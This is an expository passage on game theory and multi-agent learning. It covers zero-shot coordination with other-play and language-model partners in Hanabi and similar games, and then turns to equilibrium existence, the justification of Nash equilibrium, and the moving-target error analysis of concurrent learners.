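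Their example is the lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and are rewarded only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together will settle on one of the levers worth 1, because that maximises their reward, but another pair will probably settle on a different one. Two strangers who each pick among the nine at random match one time in nine, so their expected reward is about 0.11. Only one lever is worth 0.9, so strangers can both choose it and get 0.9.

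Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called *other-play*. A symmetry is a relabelling φ of the game that leaves everything important unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. Ordinary self-play looks for the joint policy that maximises J(π¹, π²), the expected reward the two agents share. Other-play maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all symmetries. A policy of pulling lever 3 scores 1/9 on this measure, because relabelling spreads the partner's choice over nine levers. Pulling the lever that pays 0.9 scores the full 0.9, because no symmetry moves it. In practice, each agent trains on its own randomly relabelled copy of the game.

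Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. They call such a pair of learning rules a *meta-equilibrium*, and they proved that no other meta-equilibrium gives a higher return. The designers still have to choose the same rule and recognise the same symmetries, but agreeing on one rule for many games is easier than agreeing on a convention for each game.

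The standard test is the card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers to help one another play cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A *self-play* score comes from agents that trained together. A *cross-play* score comes from pairing agents from separate training runs:

XP(π, ρ) = ½ [J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²)],

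where π and ρ are the joint policies that two runs produced.

A leading learning method of the time scored 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. The agents in each training run had developed private signals, so a hint that meant "discard your first card" to one agent meant "play your second card" to another. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and adding a task in which the agent predicts whether its cards are playable raised it to 22.07. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent.

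Agents from separate runs of one program aren't quite the strangers that the theory assumes, since real designers would write their own programs. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this difference matters. They built 22 versions of other-play that differed in network design and other details, and kept the 11 that played well with their own training partners. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This suggests that programming details matter little, though the test covered only one method and one game.

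Later methods almost closed the gap between self-play and cross-play in two-player Hanabi. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) rewards agents for acting more randomly during training. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) has agents interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had produced them, which stops private signals from developing. In three-player Hanabi, the score of other-play agents falls from 23.98 to 17.36 when all three come from different training runs. Off-belief learning leaves a much smaller gap. But agents that work well with others trained the same way may still be bad partners for anyone else, as the next experiments show.

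### Language models as partners

Hu and colleagues deliberately left labels and focal points out of the lever game. Language models read a description of the game in words, so they can use these cues as people do, but they don't always agree on which ones to use.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or give up 5 to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal. Partners with an agreed code would use the light and earn 10. Strangers who have even odds of reading the light the same way would average 0 if Alice signals and Bob guesses, but would earn 5 if she removes the wall.

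When Gemini 3 Pro was paired with GPT-5.2, Gemini took "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT took it as the natural signal for dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent. The rest of the time, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

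Agents can also differ on whether to follow a label or a payoff. In one version of the lever game, one lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and another had a big red arrow on it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would have worked if every agent had used it.

Hayler and colleagues found that a short shared instruction helped. When told to avoid any action that relied on an arbitrary convention, the models consistently removed the wall. Like other-play, this approach relies on agents agreeing on a general principle in advance. But the instruction also made the models too cautious in games where they could have established a convention as they played.

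Aharon and colleagues gave language models questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to coordinate with someone else, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer more often depended on culture. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help, but asking for the most culturally relevant option brought them up to the human level or above. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), the best of 17 models scored about 15 in Hanabi. When two different models played together, they scored somewhere between what each scored with copies of itself. They played worse than the specialised programs, but their scores didn't drop sharply with an unfamiliar partner.

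Newer models coordinate much better with unfamiliar partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 30 November 2026) gave models two hours to write a policy as a computer program. The models were told to do well with unfamiliar partners, but could test and revise their programs only in self-play. On one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 145 with their own partners and −81 with strangers. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172 respectively. The models also beat the earlier methods' scores with strangers on the other five layouts and in Yokai, and programs by different companies' models worked well together.

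They report Hanabi results separately for several kinds of unfamiliar partner, including the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions popular among human players, and a set of bots that learned from records of human games.

| Two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
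| High-entropy training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning (best version with human-trained bots) | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, given the conventions in writing | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High-entropy agents coordinate almost perfectly with one another and very badly with Will-Hanabi. They choose the same equilibrium as other agents made by the same method, but human players chose a different one. The last row comes from a neural network that trained by self-play while also learning to imitate a program written to follow the human conventions. It scored higher with Will-Hanabi than the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi scores with itself.

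Chirra and colleagues attribute the improvement over Hayler's results to stronger models and to the chance to test and revise. The models may also have been trained on similar data, which would give them a common background that the strangers in the lever game lack. Memorised solutions probably don't explain much of the improvement, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked layouts and the programs did well on two new ones.

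When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise their self-play score instead, the more capable ones scored higher with their own partners but had a larger gap between those scores and their scores with strangers. A more capable agent is better at finding an equilibrium, including one that only its training partner follows.

### Agents that can't play every policy

Nash's theorem assumes that agents can play any policy, but real agents often can't. A robot may have a broken part or be unable to tell two places apart, and a learning program may be able to represent only some policies. Bowling and Veloso asked whether equilibria still exist under such limits in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2004). They defined a *restricted equilibrium* as a joint policy in which each agent does as well as it can with the policies available to it.

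An equilibrium doesn't always exist. If both players in rock-paper-scissors have to use a deterministic policy, as ordinary Q-learners do, none of the nine joint policies is an equilibrium. In one-shot games, an equilibrium exists whenever each agent's set of available policies is closed and convex, where convex means that an agent able to play two policies can also play any mixture of them. Suppose the column player must throw Paper exactly half the time but can divide the other half between Rock and Scissors. In equilibrium, the column player throws Rock with probability 1/3 and Scissors with probability 1/6, while the row player throws Paper with probability 1/3 and Scissors with probability 2/3. The row player wins 1/6 a round on average.

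A convex set of policies isn't enough to guarantee an equilibrium in games with several states. For example, suppose a driver has to use the same probability of turning left at two junctions, and gets home by turning left at both or right at both. Always turning left and always turning right both work, but tossing a coin at each junction fails half the time. A mixture of two best responses is therefore not always a best response, which breaks the condition in Kakutani's theorem that the set of best responses be convex.

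Bowling and Veloso built a two-player zero-sum game in which each player must use the same action probabilities in every state. If the row player plays its two actions equally often, the column player's best responses are to always go left or to always go right, and any mixture does worse. They show that the game has no equilibrium under this restriction. Each player still has a policy that maximizes its guaranteed payoff, but those policies don't form an equilibrium, as they usually would in a zero-sum game.

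They also proved that equilibria do exist, at least when later payoffs count for less, if each agent has a convex set of choices in every state and can adjust its choice in one state without changing its choices in others. A policy with a few parameters that each affect many states generally fails that condition. This matters for learning because agents that are each looking for a best response can stop changing their policies only at an equilibrium of the policies they can play. If no equilibrium exists, at least one agent will always have a reason to change.

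## Whether a rational agent ought to play its part in an equilibrium

An agent that knows the others will play their parts in a particular equilibrium should play its own, but it usually doesn't know this. Game theorists have tried to show that a rational agent should play its part anyway, or that rational agents will come to expect the others to play theirs.

### A theory that defeats itself

The oldest argument comes from the 1944 book by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) reconstructs it by supposing that a satisfactory theory of rational play exists, that it recommends one policy to each player in every game, and that all the players know the theory. If the recommended policies don't form an equilibrium, at least one player who expects the others to follow the theory can gain by departing from it. The theory therefore has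 to recommend an equilibrium, because otherwise it would fail as soon as the players believed it.

When the Up-Down game is played once, a theory that recommends Up-Right defeats itself, because the row player would switch to Down. A theory that recommends Down-Left doesn't have this problem.

The argument shows that a theory of rational play, if there were one, would have to recommend an equilibrium. Nash stated the missing premise when he wrote that "a rational prediction should be unique". The battle of the sexes has three equilibria. Recommending the opera to both players would not be self-defeating, and neither would recommending the football to both, so a player who knows only that the correct theory recommends some equilibrium still doesn't know where to go. If we require the theory to treat the players alike, so that each goes to their own favourite event with the same probability,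 it can recommend only the mixed equilibrium, which is worse for both players than either of the others.

Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, argue for equilibrium without assuming a unique recommendation. They consider rules that assign each game a set of one or more joint policies, and impose three conditions:

- If two actions always give everyone the same payoffs, a player can divide probability between them in any way, and deleting one of them changes nothing else.
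- If a joint policy is acceptable in each of two games, it is also acceptable when a coin toss decides which game the players are in and they must choose before the toss.
- If one action beats all of a player's others whatever the opponents do, the player gives it some probability.

They prove that the only rule that meets all three conditions is the one that accepts every Nash equilibrium and nothing else. This is good support for equilibrium but awkward for von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument, because a theory that picks one equilibrium in the battle of the sexes has to break at least one of the conditions. The result depends on the players randomising independently. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) points out that if their actions can be correlated, correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium meet the conditions too.

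In two-player zero-sum games, having several equilibria does no harm because equilibrium policies are interchangeable. For these games, *Justifying optimal play via consistency* (Brandl and Brandt, 2019) uses similar conditions to prove that a player who meets them, and expects the opponent to meet them, must play a policy that achieves the security value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's case for such policies was weaker. In one of their arguments, each player chooses as if the opponent would see the choice before replying, and the economist Michael Bacharach objected that they gave no convincing reason to assume this.

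### Agreements that enforce themselves

Perhaps the players can settle on an equilibrium by talking before the game. If they agree on one, nobody gains by breaking the agreement as long as the others keep it, so they need no contract or police. Game theorists call such an agreement *self-enforcing*.

Robert Aumann objected to this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), using a version of the stag hunt in which a hare hunter does slightly better if the other hunter hunts the stag.

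| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Suppose one hunter promises to choose stag. If she means it, she wants her partner to choose stag, because she will get 9 instead of 0. If she intends to choose hare, she still wants her partner to choose stag, because she will get 8 instead of 7. She would make the promise in either case, so it gives her partner no information about what she will do. Her partner should still choose stag only if the probability that she will is above 7/8. In the stag hunt we used earlier, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the partner does, so she has no motive to lie.

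The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin thought Aumann's criticism was strong but suspected that talking would work anyway. A hunter who promises to hunt stag and expects her partner to believe her does best by keeping her word, since she gets 9 for stag and 8 for hare. Farrell thought the criticism was compelling if the hunter decides what to do before she promises, but less clearly so if she promises first.

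Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both ideas on students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with changing partners, and in each pair one player sent a written message saying which action they intended to take. Charness used three sets of payoffs, one of which was Aumann's multiplied by ten. When the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, 86 per cent of pairs reached the outcome that was best for both. Without messages, between 13 and 21 per cent did, depending on the payoffs. When senders had to choose before writing, the results were erratic and not very different from those without messages, much as Farrell had suggested. The students did not simply feel bound by what they had written, since in a prisoner's dilemma 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate and only about a tenth of those did.

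The experiment in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) produced results closer to Aumann's view. Both players sent messages at the same time. According to Charness, when both had announced the equivalent of stag, they chose it only 50 per cent of the time. In a similar game where the safe action paid the same whatever the other player did, the figure was 96 per cent.

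Agreements sometimes work, and how well they work depends on details that don't affect which joint policies are equilibria. In Charness's sessions, the equivalent of stag earned more on average when players could send a message first, and the equivalent of hare earned more when they couldn't. Both Stag-Stag and Hare-Hare were equilibria throughout, so a player needed to know how the others would behave to choose well.

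### What the players would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players would have to know for equilibrium to follow. One simple answer is that each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Each player's action is then a best response to the others' actions, so the actions form an equilibrium. Here, a player is rational if their action maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs, and knows something if they give it probability 1.

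Usually a player can't be sure what the others will do, and has only a *conjecture*, a probability distribution over their actions. Something is *mutually known* if every player knows it, and *commonly known* if every player also knows that every player knows it, and so on without end. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that if two players mutually know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium, even if none of these things is commonly known.

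The battle of the sexes shows why. Suppose the row player thinks the column player is equally likely to choose either event. Opera then has an expected payoff of 1 and Football of 1/2, so the row player will choose Opera. The column player knows the row player's conjecture and rationality, so must be certain that the row player will choose Opera, and will choose it too. But the row player knows the column player's conjecture and rationality, so must be certain that the column player will choose Opera, and can't think the two choices are equally likely.

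Only the players' beliefs, not their actions, have to be in equilibrium. Suppose the row player thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the column player will choose Opera, while the column player thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the row player will. These beliefs form the mixed equilibrium and leave both players indifferent between the two events, so they may go to different places and get 0.

Guaranteeing that players' beliefs form an equilibrium takes much stronger assumptions when there are three or more players. Aumann and Brandenburger describe a game in which Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. Rowena wants the coins to match and Colin wants them to differ. Matt, a third player, can decline to bet and get 2, or bet that the coins will match and get 3 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. If he thinks each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and that the coins are independent,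 the bet is worth 1.5 and he should decline. But he may give each coin the same even odds and still think there is a 3/4 chance that they match. Then the bet is worth 2.25 and he should take it. In that case, everyone agrees about each player's choice, with Rowena and Colin each equally likely to show heads or tails and Matt betting. Yet their beliefs don't form an equilibrium, because the coins would have to be independent.

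To rule out such cases, Aumann and Brandenburger assume that the conjectures are commonly known and that the players have a *common prior*, meaning that their beliefs differ only because they have received different information. Aumann and Brandenburger still assume that the payoffs and the players' rationality are mutually known, and they show by example that none of these conditions can be dropped.

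Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how one player might know what another thinks, though they don't want to make too much of it. A car buyer knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she has seen those statistics herself. Even when the conditions for equilibrium hold, they give the buyer no new reason to do anything, because she already has a belief about what the salesman will do and can choose the best response to it. Aumann and Brandenburger say outright that their framework is a language for describing what players do and believe, and that it doesn't recommend actions.

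### What common belief in rationality implies

In 1984, the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce each worked out what follows if the players' rationality and payoffs are common knowledge, but the players know nothing about one another's conjectures. We first delete every action that isn't a best response to any belief about what the others will do. We then repeat this, allowing only beliefs about the actions that remain, until no more actions can be deleted. The actions that survive are *rationalizable*.

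van Damme reaches the same set by relaxing von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument. If a theory may recommend several actions to each player, it should at least recommend only actions that would make sense to someone who expected the others to follow it. The rationalizable actions are the largest set of recommendations that passes this test.

In some games, this is enough to determine what everyone does. In the Up-Down game, Up is ruled out first and then Right, which leaves only Down-Left. Now suppose that two people each name a number from 0 to 100, and each does best by naming 10 more than half of the other's number. Whatever a player believes about the other's number, the best reply is between 10 and 60. If both know this, the range shrinks to 15–40. Each further layer of belief about the other shrinks it again, to 17.5–30 and eventually to 20, the only equilibrium. But a player who thinks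 the other will carelessly name 100 should name 60.

In the battle of the sexes, neither option can be deleted for either player, because each is the best response to the other player choosing the same one. The row player may go to the opera and the column player to the football, each expecting to meet the other there. Both have reasoned correctly from their beliefs, and both get 0.

Even if a game has only one equilibrium, common belief in rationality doesn't require the players to follow it. In matching pennies, the row player wins if two coins match and the column player wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for each player to toss their coin fairly. But the row player can justify Heads by expecting Heads from the column player. The column player would play Heads if they expected Tails from the row player, who would play Tails if they expected Tails from the column player, who would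 play Tails if they expected Heads from the row player. This loop justifies both actions for both players, so common belief in rationality allows any policy.

### Are solution concepts needed at all?

In 1982, the journal *Management Science* published an argument over whether agents need equilibrium or any other *solution concept*, a general rule that picks out joint policies as the solutions of a game. *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982) took the view that a probability is a person's own degree of belief. On this view, an agent should form beliefs about what the others will do, as it would about anything else uncertain, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. The agent doesn't need an equilibrium to find that action, and if its part in an equilibrium is a different action, it expects a lower payoff from playing it.

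Kadane and Larkey concluded that many of game theory's usual distinctions, such as whether a game has more than two players or whether it is zero-sum, matter less than they seem to. The distinction between playing once and playing repeatedly matters more. That makes sense if everything depends on beliefs, since repetition gives an agent evidence about the others. The poker results described earlier also support their view, since a player with an accurate model of a weak program won far more from it than the equilibrium player did.

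John Harsanyi replied in a comment also titled *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He wrote that solution concepts describe what it means to act rationally when all the players expect one another to be rational, and that rejecting them throws that information away. In a single round of the Up-Down game, a column player who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of Up has an expected payoff of 1.4 from Right and only 0.3 from Left, so Kadane and Larkey's rule favours Right. But if the row player is rational and knows the payoffs, they will play Down, and the column player will get 0. The column player maximised correctly but had a mistaken belief, which ignored the row player's reasons. A theory of rational play that puts no limits on beliefs can't explain this mistake.

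Harsanyi seems right that an agent should use what it knows about the others' rationality. But in the battle of the sexes, this knowledge doesn't rule out any strategy, because every strategy is rationalizable. To narrow the choice, he needed a theory that selects a single equilibrium, and in 1988 he and Reinhard Selten published one that used both payoff dominance and risk dominance. In 1995, Harsanyi wrote that he had dropped payoff dominance because of Aumann's argument about promises. That changes the theory's advice in the stag hunt from stag to hare, so a hunter who wants to follow the theory needs to know which version their partner follows.

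*On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann*, a 1983 note on the exchange, described the two approaches as "virtually first cousins", though with real differences. Aumann's later results support this. His theorem with Brandenburger concerns the kind of agents Kadane and Larkey had in mind, who maximise expected payoff given their own beliefs. He had also proved in 1987 that if such agents have a common prior and are rational in every state of the world, the distribution of their joint actions is a correlated equilibrium.

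Much of the disagreement is therefore about the common prior. If one player is certain that both will go to the opera and the other is certain that both will go to the football, no common prior can account for their beliefs. To someone who thinks probabilities are personal, neither player need be unreasonable. Harsanyi would have to show that at least one of them is, and he can't determine which one from the payoffs.

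### Why randomise in the right proportions?

Mixed equilibria raise a further difficulty. In the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, the row player chooses Opera with probability 2/3. But against the column player's equilibrium policy, Opera, Football and every mixture of the two are equally good for the row player, so the row player has no reason to prefer a probability of 2/3 to 1/2 or 1.

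The row player's probability of choosing Opera is 2/3 because that makes the column player indifferent, so it depends on the column player's payoffs. If the column player's payoff for meeting at the football rose from 2 to 4, the row player's equilibrium probability of choosing Opera would rise to 4/5, even though nothing about the row player had changed. It is hard to see why a row player who cares only about their own payoff would choose a probability that keeps the column player indifferent.

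In a two-player zero-sum game, the row player could randomise for safety, but in the battle of the sexes the equilibrium mixture isn't safe.

One solution, which Aumann and Brandenburger adopt, is to treat the mixture as a belief. Each player picks an action without randomizing, and the probability of 2/3 expresses the column player's uncertainty about which action the row player will pick. But the mixture no longer gives the row player any advice, because it describes what the column player believes.

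Harsanyi had proposed another solution in 1973, which game theorists call *purification*. Suppose that each player's payoff for meeting at their favourite event is 2 plus a bonus that depends on their mood. Each player knows their own bonus, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, each player goes to their own favourite event if their bonus is above about 0.30, and to the other's favourite if it is below. Except exactly at 0.30, each has a strict preference and no need to randomise. Their choices seem random to anyone who can't see their moods, with each player choosing their own favourite about 70 per cent of the time. If the bonus ranges only from 0 to 0.1, the cutoff falls to about 0.033 and the frequency to about 67 per cent. As the maximum bonus shrinks towards zero, the frequency approaches the 2/3 of the mixed equilibrium. Harsanyi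 proved that the equilibria of almost all games can be approximated in this way.

Purification explains how behaviour can look random in the right proportions when nobody is trying to randomise. But a cutoff of 0.30 is best for one player only if the other uses it too, and purification gives neither player a reason to expect that. The cutoffs form an equilibrium of a larger game, in which each player still needs a reason to play their part.

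### A prediction or a target

Whether it is rational to play an equilibrium is a separate question from whether people do, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* discusses the two separately. A prediction that players will reach an equilibrium can be correct even if no player has a good reason to play their part. Nash suggested that people who play a game many times may learn their way to an equilibrium, and biologists use equilibria to explain animal behaviour, since natural selection removes the less successful policies. Observing what players do tests the prediction. In Charness's sessions without messages, between 23 and 44 per cent of pairs, depending on the payoffs, ended up at neither Stag-Stag nor Hare-Hare, though this became less common in later rounds.

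What an algorithm should aim for depends on how many of the agents its designer controls. A designer who writes the programs for both players in the battle of the sexes can choose an equilibrium, say Opera-Opera, and build it into both. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument then works, because there is a unique recommendation and both programs follow it. If the designer writes only one of the programs, an equilibrium policy is a safe target in a two-player zero-sum game. In other games, Garrido-Merchán considers Nash equilibrium an inadequate target for a learner. Suppose two designers each write one program for the battle of the sexes, using the same software, which stops at the first equilibrium it finds. If one designer lists Opera first and the other lists Football first, one program may go to the opera and the other to the football, so that both get 0 even though each computed an equilibrium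 correctly.

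## How the target moves when every agent is learning

Agents might reach an equilibrium through learning, even if they have no other reason to play one. Suppose two agents interact repeatedly, and each corrects its policy whenever it could have done better. If neither has any corrections left to make, they have reached an equilibrium. But the target each agent corrects towards depends on the other's policy, which is changing at the same time. Vidal and Durfee call the question of how this affects an agent's error the *moving target function problem*.

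### Two perfect learners

In a matching game, where each agent wants to do what the other does, suppose agent i plays A and agent j plays B, so both are wrong. Each is a perfect learner: after every round, it switches to the action that would have been right in that round. In the next round i plays B and j plays A, and both are wrong again. They swap actions forever, and each agent's error stays at 1. If j had always played B, i would have been right from the second round on.

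Agent i would do better by learning less. If it stays on A, j switches to A and they match. If i changes its action with probability c after a mismatch, while j always copies i's previous action, each round multiplies the chance that they are still mismatched by c. With c at 0.5, that chance falls to one in eight after three rounds.

Standing still helps only because j is moving. If both agents stand still, they also stay mismatched forever. If each copies the other with probability 1/2 after a mismatch, there is a 1/2 chance that exactly one of them moves, and then they match. Randomness can break the deadlock even if neither agent knows how the other learns.

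### Evidence that goes out of date

An environment is *stationary* if the expected payoff of an action in a given situation doesn't change over time. Reinforcement learning methods typically assume this, as Maisonhaute and colleagues note. In a chaotic enough environment, past experience becomes useless. A partner who learns makes the environment non-stationary even if the rules and payoffs of the game never change.

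The damage depends on how much weight the learner gives to old evidence. Suppose agent i's partner in the matching game plays A for 300 rounds and then switches to B for good. If i counts all past rounds equally and copies the more common action, it will keep playing A for about 300 more rounds. Many learners instead keep a running estimate and give the newest payoff a fixed weight, α. If α is 0.1, then 22 rounds after the switch, all the payoffs from before it together carry less than 10 per cent of the weight. But the estimate never settles, because it keeps responding to chance variation in recent payoffs.

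A common rule for an agent learning alone is to shrink the weight it gives each new observation over time, fast enough to average out the noise but slowly enough to overcome a bad start. This suits a fixed target, but if the target keeps moving, the agent follows it more and more slowly.

### A formula for the error

Vidal and Durfee wanted to predict an agent's error without simulating its learning algorithm in detail. Their framework, called CLRI, describes the algorithm by three probabilities, which are the same in every state:

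- The *change rate*, c, is the probability that the agent changes a wrong action to something else.
- The *learning rate*, l, is the probability that it changes a wrong action to the right one. It can't exceed c, and the two are equal if there are only two actions.
- The *retention rate*, r, is the probability that it keeps a right action.

Here, "right" and "wrong" mean matching or not matching the target the agent has just faced. Other authors often use "learning rate" for the weight α. The *volatility*, v, is the probability that the target in a given state changes before the next step. The I in CLRI stands for impact, which determines the volatility.

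In this example, an agent has 20 actions and the volatility is 0.2. Its change rate of 1 means it always abandons a wrong action, its learning rate of 0.3 means it finds the right one 30 per cent of the time, and its retention rate of 1 means it never gives up a right one. The table shows how likely the agent is to be wrong at the next step.

| | Target stays the same (probability 0.8) | Target changes (probability 0.2) |
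|---|---|---|
| **Agent was right** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent was wrong** | 0.7 | 0.926 |

If the agent was right and the target changes, the agent keeps its old action and is certain to be wrong. If it was wrong and the target changes, it will be right only if it happens to land on the new target. When its error is e, its expected error at the next step is therefore

e′ = 0.2 × (1 − e) + (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.926) × e = 0.2 + 0.545e.

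If an agent starts with an error of 0.95, its error falls to 0.72, then 0.59, 0.52 and 0.48, and eventually settles at 0.44, where e′ = e. If the target stood still, the error would fall by 30 per cent at every step and approach 0, so all of the remaining error comes from the target's movement.

For n actions, the general formula is

e′ = 1 − r + v(nr − 1)/(n − 1) + e × [r − l + v(n(l − r) + l − c)/(n − 1)].

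One term in the published derivation doesn't follow from its assumptions, but correcting the term only raises the final error in the example from 0.440 to about 0.447.

The rates are hard to find. Vidal and Durfee derive a lower bound on an agent's learning rate from the number of examples it needs, assuming it never forgets and its target is fixed. For instance, an agent that needs 100 examples to reduce its error from 0.95 to 0.05 must have a learning rate of at least 0.029.

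### How learners unsettle one another

In a group of learners, the volatility comes from the other agents. Vidal and Durfee define the *impact* of agent j on agent i, Iⱼᵢ, as the probability that i's target changes when j changes its action. An agent j with error eⱼ changes its action with probability

pⱼ = cⱼeⱼ + (1 − rⱼ)(1 − eⱼ),

because it may abandon either a wrong action or a right one. If the other agents' changes don't cancel out, the volatility that agent i faces is

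vᵢ = 1 − Π (1 − Iⱼᵢpⱼ), multiplied over all the other agents j.

Suppose there are three other agents, each with an impact of 0.1, a change rate of 1, a retention rate of 1 and an error of 0.5. Each changes its action half the time, so each has a 5 per cent chance of moving i's target. The volatility is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, and it falls as the others' errors fall.

This creates a feedback loop. Agents that are mostly right seldom change, so they leave one another's targets alone. Agents that are mostly wrong keep changing and keep one another wrong. For two identical agents with a retention rate of 1 and an impact of I on each other, each step multiplies a small error by about 1 + cI − l. Errors die out if l is greater than cI, and otherwise grow until they reach some higher level. With 20 actions, a change rate of 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the formula gives these final errors:

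| Impact on each other | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final error | 0 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

If the impacts differ, Vidal and Durfee find that i's final error depends more on its own impact on j than on j's impact on i. When i has a large impact on j, i's mistakes keep j changing, and j's changes keep moving i's target. When i has little impact on j, j soon settles down and i can learn a target that has stopped moving. A designer who wants every agent to end up behaving correctly should therefore try to keep the impacts low.

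### Testing the formula in a market

Vidal and Durfee tested the framework on a simulated market with one buyer and two sellers. Each seller chose one of 20 prices, and the buyer always bought from the cheaper one. The sellers didn't know this and learned from their profits. Seller i always gave its newest profit a weight of 0.1, while seller j used one of three weights. For each of j's weights, Vidal and Durfee averaged i's error over 100 runs. Depending on j's weight, i's error either fell from the start or rose before it fell. It eventually came close to 0 as the price approached the sellers' costs.

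To reproduce these curves, they set the retention rates to 1 and estimated each seller's impact on the other as 0.17. This is how often one seller would move from a price at or above the other's to a price below it if all prices were equally likely. But they chose the learning and change rates by trying different values. When j also used a weight of 0.1, they set both rates to 0.005 for both sellers. For the third curve, they gave j a learning rate of 0.055 and a change rate of 0.8.

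The match between the curves is a weak test of Vidal and Durfee's theory, though they call it "solid evidence". A formula that can produce a rise followed by a fall will often fit such a curve if its user can choose the rates afterwards. The fitted rates did increase as j gave more weight to recent payoffs, as expected, which supports the framework. The starting error is harder to explain. Vidal and Durfee put it at 0.5 because the sellers began at random, but a seller who picks one of 20 prices at random should miss a single correct price 95 per cent of the time.

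They also applied the framework to an experiment by Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, in which 100 agents tried to settle on a shared convention. The framework's predictions came within 0.05 of the observed errors over a wide range of delays between updates. As before, they chose one constant by experiment.

The simplified formula also assumes that whether an agent's target moves is independent of whether the agent is right, and that whether one agent is right is independent of whether another is. In the matching game, the agents are always both right or both wrong. When they are wrong, j is likely to change its action, which moves i's target, but when they are right, neither target moves, so i never loses a correct action. With an impact of 1, the simplified formula predicts that both agents will be wrong about 90 per cent of the time, although Vidal and Durfee acknowledge that learners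 in such games are known to end up matching.

They expected independence to hold better in markets, where one seller's correct bid should give no information about another's. That is doubtful even in their own test, because two sellers can't both be bidding correctly while prices are well above cost. If seller i has correctly undercut seller j, then j has lost the sale and should lower its price.

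### Averages that settle while play does not

In *fictitious play*, a learning procedure from 1951, each player chooses the best reply to how often the other has taken each action so far. Suppose two players use it in matching pennies, where the row player wins if the coins match. If both start with heads and repeat their last action when heads and tails are equally good, the row player shows heads for 3 rounds, tails for 10, heads for 18 and tails for 26. The runs keep getting longer, and the player never stops switching. But the row player's overall share of heads swings less and less, from 100 per cent at the end of the first run to 23, 68 and 37 per cent at the ends of the next three. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games these overall frequencies converge to an equilibrium, which here is 50 per cent heads.

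Players who adjust their probabilities gradually also cycle. Let p and q be the probabilities that the row and column players show heads. The row player gains by raising p whenever q is above 1/2, and the column player gains by lowering q whenever p is above 1/2. If both follow their payoff gradients in tiny steps, the point (p, q) circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, and its average over each lap is the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.05, the distance grows by about 2 per cent per step until the point reaches the edge of the square of possible policies.

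Researchers distinguish *average-iterate* convergence, in which the average of all the policies so far approaches equilibrium, from *last-iterate* convergence, in which the current policy does. Average-iterate convergence is enough if someone runs the learners to obtain a good policy, because they can save and use the average. Many poker programs work this way. It is less useful to an agent that has to play while it learns. For example, when p is 0.8, an opponent who knows this can show tails and win an average of 0.6 a round.

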